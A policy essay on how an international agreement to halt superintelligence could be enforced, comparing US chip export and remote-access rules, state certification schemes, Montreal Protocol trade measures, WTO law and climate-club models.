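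Under the central provision, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP, the American measure of chip computing power, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 H100s exceed the threshold. The National Law Review estimates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or five racks of 72, also exceed it.

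A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The rule is aimed mainly at China, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, and the National Law Review counts 22. On Katten's list, five are in East, South-East or Central Asia (China, North Korea, Burma, Cambodia and Afghanistan), five in the Middle East (Iran, Iraq, Syria, Lebanon and Yemen), two in Europe (Russia and Belarus) and four in the Americas (Cuba, Venezuela, Nicaragua and Haiti). The other eight are in Africa: Libya, Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, Eritrea, Zimbabwe, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

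Several provisions deal with obvious ways around the threshold:

- Data centres that share resources or workloads count as one, even if only software links them, so an operator cannot escape by dividing its chips among several sites.
- The rule covers customers elsewhere who train models for a restricted company or supply models to one.
- If a data centre later begins to serve restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips. The operator then needs a licence, even if it played no part in importing them.

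The last provision lets the United States regulate the use of chips whose export it allowed years ago. National Law Review (2026) adds that data centres already serving restricted companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027. BIS will consider applications case by case. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not explained what factors it will weigh, or what happens to a data centre that has applied but has no licence when the 90 days end. Computing power used only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social networks do, is exempt.

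The rule depends heavily on know-your-customer checks, in which a business establishes who its customers are and who owns them. A chip supplier must get information about the data centre's checks, including whether people or companies from restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. BIS wants to catch Chinese companies that restructure or spin off a subsidiary to avoid the rule. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

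Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* describes earlier guidance in which BIS told exporters to be suspicious of a cloud provider that could not confirm that its users were headquartered outside China. BIS also told them to check whether a data centre could run advanced chips on more than 10 megawatts of power.

The rule also restricts shipments to some destinations regardless of how the chips will be used. Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will end up with forbidden users. Recipients with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The United Arab Emirates has separate, looser rules. Most shipments there need a licence, but BIS presumes approval, and companies on an approved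 list need none. About 45 destinations now require licences, according to Legal 500.

Governments that help their companies evade the rule may face penalties themselves. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or additions to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. According to Crowell & Moring, BIS can list a foreign company for acting against American interests even if the company has broken no US law. If The Vanguard USA's account is accurate, the United States has begun to treat a host country's lax supervision as grounds for trade penalties. A coalition would need a similar policy towards regulatory havens.

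### Doubts about the rule

The legal basis for the rule is uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing power fell outside export controls, because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*), but it has not become law.

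BIS now maintains that its 2023 controls have always covered some chip rentals, because they require a licence for chips in a foreign data centre if a restricted company uses more than half of the computing power. It has told companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. A court might reject BIS's interpretation. States drafting an AI agreement could avoid such a dispute by requiring each member to pass a law that covers renting chips as well as selling them.

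The rule also leaves a large gap within the United States. The National Law Review concludes that the text does not cover computing power rented from an American data centre, because the chips have not left the country. A Chinese company may therefore have to stop using a data centre in Malaysia but remain free to rent the same kind of chips in the United States. This resembles the MIRI draft's preference for having outsiders use chips that members can monitor, but the rule provides no inspectors.

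### What the threshold would let through

The threshold of 12 million TPP would be far too high for an agreement like MIRI's, although WilmerHale calls it "notably low". Dividing 12 million by the eight bits of the usual number format gives 1.5 million trillion, or 1.5×10^18, operations per second. If a training run achieves half of that, as the MIRI draft assumes, it performs 7.5×10^17 useful operations per second. The table shows how long it would take to reach each of the draft's limits at this rate, and how long the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored would take.

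| Limit in the MIRI draft | 16 H100s | 12 million TPP (about 758 H100s) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins, 10^22 FLOP | 7.3 days | 3.7 hours |
| Ban on further training of existing models, 10^23 FLOP | Ten weeks | 37 hours |
| Ban on training, 10^24 FLOP | Two years | 15.4 days |

A customer just under the American threshold could perform about 2.4×10^25 operations in a year, or 24 times the amount at which the MIRI ban begins. It could also rent similar computing power from another, unconnected data centre for a second project. The MIRI draft begins to monitor hardware at sixteen H100s, which have a combined TPP of about 253,000. The American threshold is 47 times as high.

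The two limits differ because they serve different purposes. The United States wants to stay ahead of China, and a few hundred chips make little difference when the leading companies use tens of thousands or more. MIRI wants to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, and a few hundred chips could be enough to train one.

Lowering the American threshold to MIRI's level would be expensive. Sixteen H100s fill only two ordinary servers, so cloud providers would have to investigate who owns many small firms and university laboratories. The MIRI draft avoids some of this work by requiring monitoring of what the chips do instead of who rents them. It would still need identity checks to detect a customer using many small accounts, but these could focus on patterns of use that inspectors found suspicious.

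A coalition would have to replace the list of countries too. Under the American rule, emigrant researchers could found a company in a small state with no arms embargo and rent as many chips as they liked, provided the company did no work for restricted companies. A list of non-parties would cover that company, but its founders could then register a subsidiary in a member state. The American rule's ownership checks are a useful model because they trace a company's ownership to its ultimate parent.

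Chips that non-party states already have are harder to deal with. The American rule can influence a data centre in Malaysia because its operator wants to keep buying American chips, which BIS can refuse to license. The MIRI draft already denies new chips to non-parties, so the coalition could not threaten to stop sales to a non-party that rented its remaining chips to foreign developers. The coalition could cut off the state's own access to rented chips and models, but the government would have little reason to give in if it earned more from hosting developers than its businesses lost.

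## Penalising trade with outsiders

A state that earns money by hosting foreign developers usually sells other things abroad as well. Even if it has given up on new chips and rented computing power, the coalition can still make hosting expensive by penalising its trade. The designs contain three penalties of this kind:

- A ban on AI services stops companies in non-party states from selling chatbots, programming assistants and similar systems to customers in member states.
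- A ban on goods made with AI stops imports of any product that someone designed or made with a model from an outside state.
- General tariffs and sanctions apply to the outsider's other trade, whether or not AI had any part in it.

MIRI wants the ban on AI services mainly to stop outside firms from undercutting members' firms. The ban is the easiest of the three measures to administer, since a foreign service has a seller, a contract and a payment that a government can block. But it costs an outside state only what that state would have earned from selling AI, and most outside states would have few chips and little AI to sell. MIRI would also restrict raw materials and other inputs for the AI supply chain, but these too matter only to a state with an AI industry. To pressure a state that merely hosts a few developers, a coalition has to restrict its other exports.

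### Certifying states

The ban on goods made with AI comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose jurisdictional certification, a scheme in which an international body certifies whole states, not firms, as meeting AI oversight standards. It would work as follows:

1. A group of states founds an International AI Organization (IAIO), which sets minimum standards together with national regulators and companies.
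2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own companies. In the report's example, a state would license training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the companies that do large runs, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The IAIO checks whether a state's law meets the standards and whether its regulator can enforce them. If so, it certifies the state.
4. Certified states forbid imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to export chips and models to those states.

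Trager and colleagues would allow licensed training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the threshold at which the MIRI draft bans training altogether. Their proposal also excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could keep its certificate while running a dangerous military project. An agreement to halt superintelligence could not allow that.

Certifying states has advantages over certifying firms. National regulators can inspect the leading companies without showing the companies' secrets to an international body, and a small state can ask the IAIO to monitor its companies on its behalf. A careful company in an outside state also loses its foreign customers along with a reckless one, so it has a reason to lobby its government for better regulation.

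Aviation already works partly in this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other governments supervise their airlines to international standards, and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if its government does not. China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if the issuing state's requirements meet the same standards. Trager and colleagues point out that accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of that improvement. Aviation officials also have an easier job than customs officers would under the AI scheme, because they know which country an airline comes from.

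### How the scheme spreads

In the basic version, each certified state decides whether to restrict trade with uncertified ones. In the strong version, a state must put the restrictions into its own law before the IAIO will certify it. Trager, Kreps and Harack write in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that the scheme could start with a few major players. Each state that joined would close its market to the states still outside, giving those states more reason to join.

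Suppose the founders account for half the world market and five other states for a tenth each. The most willing of the five will join once half the market is closed to it, and the others once 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent is closed. Under the strong version, the first state joins and closes its own market to outsiders, which raises the closed share to 60 percent and brings in the next state. This continues until all five have joined. If new members could keep trading with outsiders, the closed share would stay at half and only the first state would join.

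The same process can work in reverse. If a founder with a quarter of the world market left, too little of the market would be closed to outsiders for the three least willing states to stay. Their departure would then drive out the other two. Trager and colleagues think the exit of a key state could reduce the strong version to the basic one, if the agreement survived at all. They also expect the strong version to need more political will at the start.

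Its main attraction is that states would not have to agree on a punishment each time. Normally, each state would like to leave enforcing an agreement to the others. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) argues that the strong version reverses this problem, because states would have to act together to avoid enforcement. This is only partly right, because a law on imports does little unless customs officers apply it. If a large member's officers did not, the IAIO would have to withdraw that member's certificate, and every other member would then have to restrict its trade with a major partner. A governing board that included those members would probably look for reasons to wait.

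### A shirt designed with an uncertified model

Trager and colleagues want import standards to require that any AI involved in developing a product was trained in a certified jurisdiction. Suppose a fashion company in a certified state uses a model trained in an uncertified state to design a shirt, then sends the pattern to a factory in a second certified state, which sews the shirts and ships them to a third. As worded, the standard would require the third state to turn the shirts away.

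Customs officers could not tell from a shirt which model its designer had used. An identical shirt designed with a certified model, or by hand, would be legal, so they would have to rely on paperwork. Trager and colleagues mention the certificates that follow timber from forest to shop, and techniques for recording the origin of digital files. But an inspector can compare the timber a sawmill buys with the planks it sells, whereas a designer can run a downloaded model on a laptop and leave no record. A company that lied would therefore run little risk of being caught. Honest companies would still have to ask every supplier which models its staff had used.

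The penalty would also mostly hurt the wrong people. The factory, in a certified state, would lose the whole order, while the uncertified state may have earned a few cents from the design, or nothing if the model was free to download.

A coalition could limit the ban to goods that contain the model, such as a car that uses it to drive. It could also forbid companies in member states to use uncertified models, and enforce that rule at the company instead of at the border. Makers of medicines and aircraft parts already keep detailed design records for regulators, so it might be reasonable to ask them about AI as well. These measures are all workable, but they put little pressure on a state whose exports have no connection with its AI.

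Members could put more pressure on such a state by presuming that everything made there involved local AI unless the exporter proved otherwise. Its shirt factories, for example, would have to document their software or lose their customers. In practice, this would be close to a general trade penalty.

### What the Montreal Protocol banned

Negotiators faced a similar problem in the 1980s. The Montreal Protocol, agreed in 1987, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators, aerosols and electronics cleaning. Article 4 restricts trade with states that have not joined. The table draws on the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) and adds the nearest equivalent in AI.

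| Trade with non-parties | What the parties did | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| The main CFCs and halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) | Banned imports from January 1990 and all exports from January 1993 | Chips, models and AI services |
| Goods containing these chemicals | Listed six categories, including refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosols, in an annex that took effect in May 1992 | Cars and other devices that run a model |
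| Goods made with the chemicals but not containing them | Decided in 1993 that a ban was not feasible | The shirt |
| Technology for making or using the chemicals | Agreed to discourage exports and not to subsidise them | Chipmaking equipment |

The 1993 decision, recorded in UNEP's *Decision V/17*, followed a study by the protocol's technical panel. The panel found that laboratories could detect traces of the chemicals in some goods, though at great expense, but not in others, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. It concluded that the cost of testing greatly outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer. Testing shirts for the use of AI would be harder still, because a model leaves no chemical trace.

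Article 4's trade restrictions depended more on a country's behaviour than on whether it had joined the protocol. UNEP's *Article 4*, the treaty text kept by the United Nations Environment Programme, lets parties trade with a non-party if they find that it fully complies with the phase-out and has submitted data to prove it. The non-party must also comply with Article 4 itself by restricting its own trade with other outsiders. The protocol has therefore included something close to the strong version of certification since 1987.

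Another rule gave exporting countries a reason to recruit new members. The protocol counts a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties, so those exports counted towards its own consumption limit unless the buying country joined.

Membership grew quickly. According to Mavroidis and Tarr, in *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, some 46 nations originally adopted the protocol, and it later became the first environmental treaty in United Nations history that every state had ratified. The OECD counted 163 parties in 1997.

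### The trade ban or the fund

The economist Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, calls the trade ban the main incentive to join and comply, and says the parties never had to impose it because the threat was enough. Legally, this is not quite right, since the ban on importing CFCs from non-parties began in January 1990, when many states had not yet joined. Barrett presumably means that the parties did not have to cut off much trade.

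South Korea is the best example for his view. It was rapidly expanding its production of ozone-depleting chemicals, from 36 percent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected giving up the chemicals to cost far more than it would receive in aid. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and Article 4 threatened its access to American and European markets. It joined in 1992.

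Korea made this choice while the parties were still considering a ban on goods made with CFCs, which would have covered much of its electronics. The threat of a ban may have helped persuade Korea to join, although the parties abandoned the idea as impracticable a year later, in 1993. The same threat might be less effective for an AI coalition, since exporters could point to that decision.

The trade ban did much less to attract poorer countries. It was in the protocol from the beginning, yet very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before 1990. India and China, which together had nearly 40 percent of the world's population, said they would join only if they received enough financial help. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if India and China joined. Membership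 then rose rapidly.

The OECD concludes that the fund was critical in bringing in India and China, and that the trade restrictions then made joining the best choice for nearly everyone else. It says the two effects cannot be fully separated. Barrett also counts the fund among the protocol's strengths, so he and the OECD differ in emphasis. Judging by the timing, the fund deserves more credit than he gives it. The trade ban worked best on states that sold a lot to members, and it became stronger once the fund had brought in more members.

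Trager and colleagues cite a review by Hoffman and colleagues (2022), which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their intended effects. The penalties may not have caused this success, because states may be more willing to attach them to treaties they already intend to obey.

The ozone treaty also had unusually favourable conditions. Substitutes for CFCs proved cheaper than expected, and the companies that made CFCs were well placed to sell the replacements. A shirt company could switch to a certified AI model almost as easily. But a developer who wants to build superintelligence has no permitted substitute under the MIRI draft, and losing a market for shirts or electronics would matter little to that developer. Trade penalties would have to influence the developer through a government that cares about its other exporters.

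The Montreal Protocol could also work even if some states joined late. Korea joined five years after the protocol was agreed, and its emissions in the meantime did limited damage to the ozone layer. The same delay could defeat an AI agreement if a single dangerous training run can do irreversible harm.

### Article XII of the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft provides for penalties on trade unrelated to AI in Article XII. The article applies when there is credible evidence that a state or another actor is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence, or is about to try. A member may then take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyber operations, the seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies and other urgent cases, Scher and colleagues want members to try milder measures first, such as:

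- trade restrictions or economic sanctions
- restrictions on assets
- visa bans
- an appeal to the United Nations Security Council

The draft sets no order for trying these four, and it allows others. It applies the whole sequence to members, states that never joined and states that have left. For a state outside the agreement, a "violation" presumably means conduct that would break the rules if a member did it.

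Under Article XII, a state that stays outside the agreement but does not develop AI can keep trading normally. MIRI's post on non-party states recommends trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans against states with many advanced chips if inducements fail to persuade them to join. The post cites Article XII in support, but the article covers only dangerous projects. Members could still impose these penalties on their own authority, subject to trade law.

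Article XII also does not oblige any member to impose sanctions, so a member could keep trading with the target and take over business that other members had given up. Montreal's Article 4 requires each party to ban the listed trade, and the strong version of certification makes the ban a condition of membership. This part of the draft otherwise sets out penalties in some detail, and copying Montreal's wording would fix the gap.

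A thousand H100s could pass the draft's training limit in twelve days, and sanctions usually take far longer than that to change a government's policy. Once a large cluster is running, members would probably treat the case as urgent and skip the milder measures. Sanctions would be more useful earlier, while a government was still inviting developers and building data centres. Article XII allows some early action, because evidence of an imminent intention is enough, but a state that had only begun to recruit developers might not meet that test.

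The UN Security Council could impose sanctions that bind every state, including other non-parties. Scher and colleagues cite the council's sanctions on Iran, most of which it lifted after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. That case suggests a target needs a clear way to end the penalties. But any of the council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, so Russia, Britain or France could block sanctions even if the United States and China agreed on them.

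### Whether members would impose the penalties

A threat works only if the target believes it, and trade penalties usually cost the state that imposes them. Barrett observes that punishments tend to become less credible as they become more severe. He gives a dispute over American steel tariffs as an example of a credible punishment. After the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against the tariffs, the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American products, including citrus fruit from Florida. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in 2003, shortly before the European tariffs were due to begin.

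Europeans would have paid more for orange juice, so Barrett oversimplifies when he says that such retaliation harms only the target. But the cost to Europe would have been small, and European steelmakers stood to gain. By contrast, he doubts that members of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would have suspended a large seller of emission permits for breaking the rules. Suspension would have raised permit prices for every country that needed to buy them.

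By this standard, the ban on AI services is highly credible, because members' AI companies would gain from it and customers could usually find a substitute. The danger is that members would keep the ban for those gains, even against states that posed no threat. A ban on goods made with AI would benefit members' companies less and burden importers with paperwork, so governments would be tempted to enforce it loosely. General sanctions are the least credible of the three, because members' consumers and exporters would lose money immediately, while all states would share the reduction in risk.

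The size of the target state matters as much as the type of penalty. Suppose members buy $5 billion of goods a year from a small state with an economy of $20 billion, and other suppliers charge 5 percent more. An embargo would cost the members $250 million a year, while the small state would lose sales worth a quarter of its annual output. If members instead bought $500 billion a year from a large state, at the same 5 percent difference, the embargo would cost them $25 billion a year, and the large state could retaliate. General sanctions are therefore a more believable threat against a small potential haven than against a major power with its own chips.

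Barrett warns that strong penalties can also backfire, because parties may weaken an agreement's rules so that nobody has to impose its punishments. In the certification scheme, they could do this most easily by setting low standards or certifying states with weak regulators. The MIRI draft's numerical limits are harder to weaken unnoticed, but its governing council would still have to decide what counts as credible evidence.

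States that had no part in writing the rules may also reject a penalty for ignoring them. Barrett recalls that when Britain brought climate change before the Security Council, many countries without a seat on the Council were angry that a small group might decide the matter. He fears that broad trade restrictions in support of an unfair agreement would simply cause a trade war. An AI agreement run by the United States and China would invite the same complaint. Trager and colleagues would give seats on the IAIO's board to states without frontier AI, which might reduce the resentment but would make it harder to agree on strict standards.

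### What trade law allows

WTO rules generally forbid members to ban one another's imports or to treat one member's goods worse than another's. The rules on services are looser, because many apply only to services that a state has agreed to open to foreigners. All three penalties could break these rules unless an exception applied. Trager and colleagues think that, at first sight, restrictions on AI products and AI inputs are compatible with trade law, though they note that it is debatable whether that law covers AI at all.

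The agreements on goods and services both contain general exceptions, which allow measures necessary to protect human life or health. A state may not use these exceptions for arbitrary discrimination or as a disguised restriction on trade. To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO judges consider how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how severely it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect their proposed controls to pass this test as long as they effectively reduce the risks.

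A ban on AI services from states without adequate supervision might well qualify for the exceptions. But if members defended it as protection for their own firms' profits, as MIRI does, opponents could argue that it was disguised protectionism. The ban on shirts would be harder to justify, because it would be unenforceable and so contribute little to safety, and a rule against using uncertified models would be a milder alternative. Trager and colleagues say only that the exceptions "arguably" cover how a product was made, as opposed to the product itself.

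The best argument for general tariffs comes from climate policy. Mavroidis and Tarr propose that a group of states charge outsiders a uniform tariff of up to 10 percent. They believe a WTO panel would uphold it, though they admit it raises unsettled questions. They rely partly on an exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources, which would not help an AI coalition. Changing WTO rules would take too long, because the two amendments members have adopted each took about twenty years to become law.

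Mavroidis and Tarr also draw on a dispute over American restrictions on imported shrimp, in which the WTO ruled that a state must accept goods from countries that achieve the same environmental objective by different means. An AI coalition's trade measures would therefore be easier to defend legally if it penalised poor oversight instead of non-membership and exempted outsiders with equivalent rules, as the Montreal Protocol does.

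The strong version of certification could fail this test. The IAIO would deny a certificate to a state that supervised its own AI perfectly but refused to restrict trade with its neighbours. That state could argue that members were punishing it for its trade policy rather than its AI. Members would then have to show that shutting out uncertified AI everywhere was necessary for safety.

International standards would help the coalition's case, because the WTO's agreement on technical regulations favours rules based on them. But under that agreement, a body is international only if it is open to all WTO members. The IAIO could start with a few states and still qualify, provided it let others apply.

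There are separate exceptions for security. Trager and colleagues stress that a state may take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The action must also fit one of several listed circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. In a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that it could judge whether such an emergency existed, rather than leave that to the state. A coalition could probably make the case for an emergency against a state that was trying to build superintelligence, but it would have difficulty if the state had merely refused to sign.

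Members would have the strongest legal case if the Security Council ordered the sanctions, because WTO rules allow states to carry out their obligations under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace and security. Without such an order, the coalition might impose the penalties anyway and accept the legal consequences. If the WTO ruled against the coalition, the target could eventually impose retaliatory tariffs. A small state's tariffs would do little harm to the United States or China, but a large trading partner could threaten damaging ones, as the European Union did over steel.

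## Membership benefits and the climate-club model

The uniform tariff that Mavroidis and Tarr defend builds on the work of the economist William Nordhaus, who studied whether trade penalties could hold a climate agreement together. His model also provides a way to compare such penalties with the fourth instrument, the benefits that a coalition reserves for its members.

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) starts from the problem of free-riding, in which a country enjoys a shared benefit without paying its part of the cost. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to others. Each country would therefore rather have the others make the cuts, and under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, no climate treaty can bind a country without its consent.

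### Why voluntary climate agreements stay small

If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, a country with a tenth of the world economy suffers about $2.50 of it, so a purely selfish government would tax carbon at $2.50 a tonne. In general, a country with a share θ of world output chooses a price of θ × γ, where γ is the global damage per tonne. The average price across all countries, weighted by output, is γ × Σθ². With ten economies of equal size, Σθ² is 0.1, so the average is a tenth of the efficient price, γ. For the actual sizes of national economies, Nordhaus puts the average at about 12 percent of the efficient price.

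Countries can do only slightly better by acting together. A group that counts the damage to all its members sets a higher carbon price than any of them would alone. Each new member raises the price further, so every member would save more by leaving while the others stay. In a simple version of the model with identical countries, only groups of two or three are stable. Nordhaus also ran his full model with the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol and no penalty for leaving, and the group fell apart in every simulation.

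### The climate club

Nordhaus's remedy is a climate club, a group of states that agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Each member may reach the minimum price through a tax or tradable permits.

Nordhaus proposes a tariff on all goods from countries outside the climate club, regardless of their carbon content, because he wants to change governments' decisions about joining. A tariff on carbon content would miss most emissions, because much of what a country burns never goes into its exports. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 percent of the electricity it generates. A ban on shirts designed with an uncertified AI model would likewise miss uses of the model that don't contribute to exports.

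A small tariff can also benefit the states that impose it, partly because foreign exporters lower their prices to keep their customers. This partly answers Barrett's doubt that members would carry out costly threats. But the benefit holds only for modest tariffs, and Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. He proposes amending trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation, and he warns governments not to use the method "for every worthy initiative".

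Nordhaus's model divides the world into 15 regions and uses data for 2011. Each region joins the club if joining makes it richer, after counting climate damage, the cost of cutting emissions and the effects of tariffs. He tested four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10 percent, and looked for clubs that no group of regions would gain by joining or leaving. No region joined without a tariff, and when there was one, the outcome depended on the carbon price members had to adopt.

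| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if every region joins | Tariff needed for all or nearly all of the possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 2–3% |
| $25 | 18% | 2–3% |
| $50 | 36% | 5% |
| $100 | 72% | Little gain except near 10%, and some regions still stay out |

The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of membership rises steeply with the carbon price, while the cost of the tariff stays the same. Most regions would then rather pay the tariff than join, and the tariff also hurts them less because few members are left to impose it. At mid-range tariffs, a club with a $100 target achieved a lower average carbon price than one with a $50 target.

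Nordhaus calculates whether the United States would benefit from joining a club that the other rich countries had formed with a carbon price of $25. Without tariffs, joining would cost it an extra $11.6 billion a year in emission cuts and spare it $3.4 billion in climate damage, for a net loss of $8.2 billion. If the club imposed a 4 percent tariff on outsiders, the United States would lose $15.6 billion by staying out, and by joining it would gain $36.7 billion from tariffs on the remaining outsiders. Joining would then leave it $44.1 billion better off than staying out.

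Most of that gain depends on having outsiders to tax. If every other region had already joined, the United States' main incentive to join would be to escape the club's tariff, which at 2 percent would cost it about $10 billion a year. That is still more than $8.2 billion, but no longer by a wide margin.

### Later models

The assumption that outsiders won't retaliate against the tariff is hard to believe for China or the United States. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, instead let outsiders respond with their own tariffs. Their model has 19 countries and regions and 18 industries. For each set of founders, they look for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join.

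| Founders | Highest price that all accept, per tonne | Cut in global emissions | Share of the ideal cut (41%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | $36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| European Union and United States | $53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| European Union, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour published the final version in September 2025, and it gives the same range of 33 to 68 percent. Tariffs on carbon content alone would achieve only 3.4 percent of the reduction that full cooperation could add. If the European Union and the United States found the club, close trading partners such as Canada, Turkey and South Korea join in the first round. China joins in the fifth, and India and Australia join last.

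Bourany (2025), in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, is less hopeful about universal membership because no tariff in his model is high enough to secure both a high carbon tax and full participation. The best club lowers its carbon tax, imposes large tariffs and still leaves several fossil-fuel producers outside. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour differ with him over who should be in the club, but in both models a club has to ask less of its members to attract more of them.

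A climate club can also set reluctant countries an easier target. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson 2024) proposes a first tier of large economies that set their own carbon price and threaten tariffs on any country that does not charge at least a fixed fraction of it. In the results, which Iverson corrected for a calibration error in December 2024, the United States and the European Union form the first tier and every other country charges 43 percent of their price. Global emission cuts reach 32 percent of the efficient level, compared with 7 percent when every country acts alone and 9 percent under an ordinary club of the same two members.

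This result depends heavily on the fraction of 43 percent. Iverson assumes that the fraction the first tier can demand rises with its share of the world economy, and he admits that the formula is ad hoc. If the first tier could demand 93 percent, the club would reach the efficient level. Nobody has tested how much the United States and the European Union could demand before other countries retaliated.

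### When a state would join

The same condition underlies all of these models, and it applies to an AI agreement too. A state that follows its own interest joins if:

penalties avoided + member benefits > compliance cost + gain from staying out

The gain from staying out is income that only an outsider can earn, such as fees from developers who want to avoid the rules. Each incentive should count only once, so if only members may own chips, this counts as either a benefit of joining or a penalty for staying out, not both. The condition also leaves out any safety the state would enjoy whether or not it joined.

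The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars a year, for three small states that face the same rules.

| | Exporter | Poor state with little trade | Would-be host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties avoided | 120 | 5 | 120 |
| Member benefits | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Compliance cost | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gain from staying out | 10 | 2 | 400 |
| Net gain from joining | 120 | 13 | −270 |

The exporter would join even without the benefits. If its government saw only an even chance that members would impose the penalties, it would value avoiding them at 60 and still gain 60 by joining. The poor state joins only because of the benefits, as India and China did when the Montreal Protocol acquired a fund. Trade penalties hardly affect it, and without the 30 million it would lose 17 million a year by joining.

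The would-be host gains far more by staying out than by joining. Members could try to outbid the developers, but a government that can get money by threatening to host them has a reason to keep threatening, and its neighbours would notice. Reducing the 400 million would usually be better, since the host can earn it only if its customers can get chips.

The condition treats a state as a single actor that carefully weighs its gains and losses. In practice, the ministers who decide may receive the hosting fees while exporters bear the penalties. A proud or frightened government may also refuse an offer that would make the country richer.

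For a small state without an AI industry, an agreement to halt AI development resembles Nordhaus's $12.50 club. The state gives up little by promising not to train large models, so modest incentives might be enough to make it join. The United States and China would give up a great deal, as members of his $100 club would, and no other state has the market power to compel them. They would join only if they feared the technology or one another.

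### What members would receive

The designs offer members four main benefits: lawful possession of monitored chips, shared computing power, technical help, and money towards the cost of compliance. How much each benefit encourages a state to join depends on whether the state could get it without joining.

| Benefit | Whether members can withhold it from outsiders | Who would value it most |
|---|---|---|
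| Lawful possession of monitored chips | Yes for new chips, as long as members control the supply | States that want an AI industry of their own |
| Shared computing power | Yes, although the MIRI draft lets outsiders rent it at first | States that cannot afford chips |
| Technical help | Partly, since outsiders can read published methods | States with small or new regulators |
| Money towards costs | Yes | Poor states |
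| A lower risk of catastrophe | No | Any state that believes in the danger |

Computing power works unusually well as a membership benefit. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of ways for groups to govern AI collectively, describes it as trivial to meter and to deny. A coalition could give a university in a member state a million hours of chip time and cancel the account if the state left, but it could not take back a training course for inspectors. However, the survey concludes that, for the same reason, owners of such a resource tend to keep it to themselves.

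The survey finds that American and European public programmes provide large-scale computing, though their users do not govern them. It also describes how participants can train a shared model without pooling their hardware, each using its own machines. An agreement like MIRI's could hardly offer this for large models, because it restricts research on spreading a training run over many small sites. Members could still share supervised data centres for permitted work, such as medical diagnosis.

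As long as outsiders can rent chips at the normal price, a state that joins gains only a discount from shared computing. A large discount would make membership more attractive without banning rental to outsiders.

### Whether sharing money weakens a club

Nordhaus leaves side payments out of his model because he thinks they destabilise agreements. Suppose three countries gain 300 by cooperating, any two can decide how to divide it, and they begin with 100 each. Two of them can then vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80, but the third can offer one of those two a better deal, and so on without end. He makes an exception for very poor countries, which he would excuse from the club's obligations until their incomes rise.

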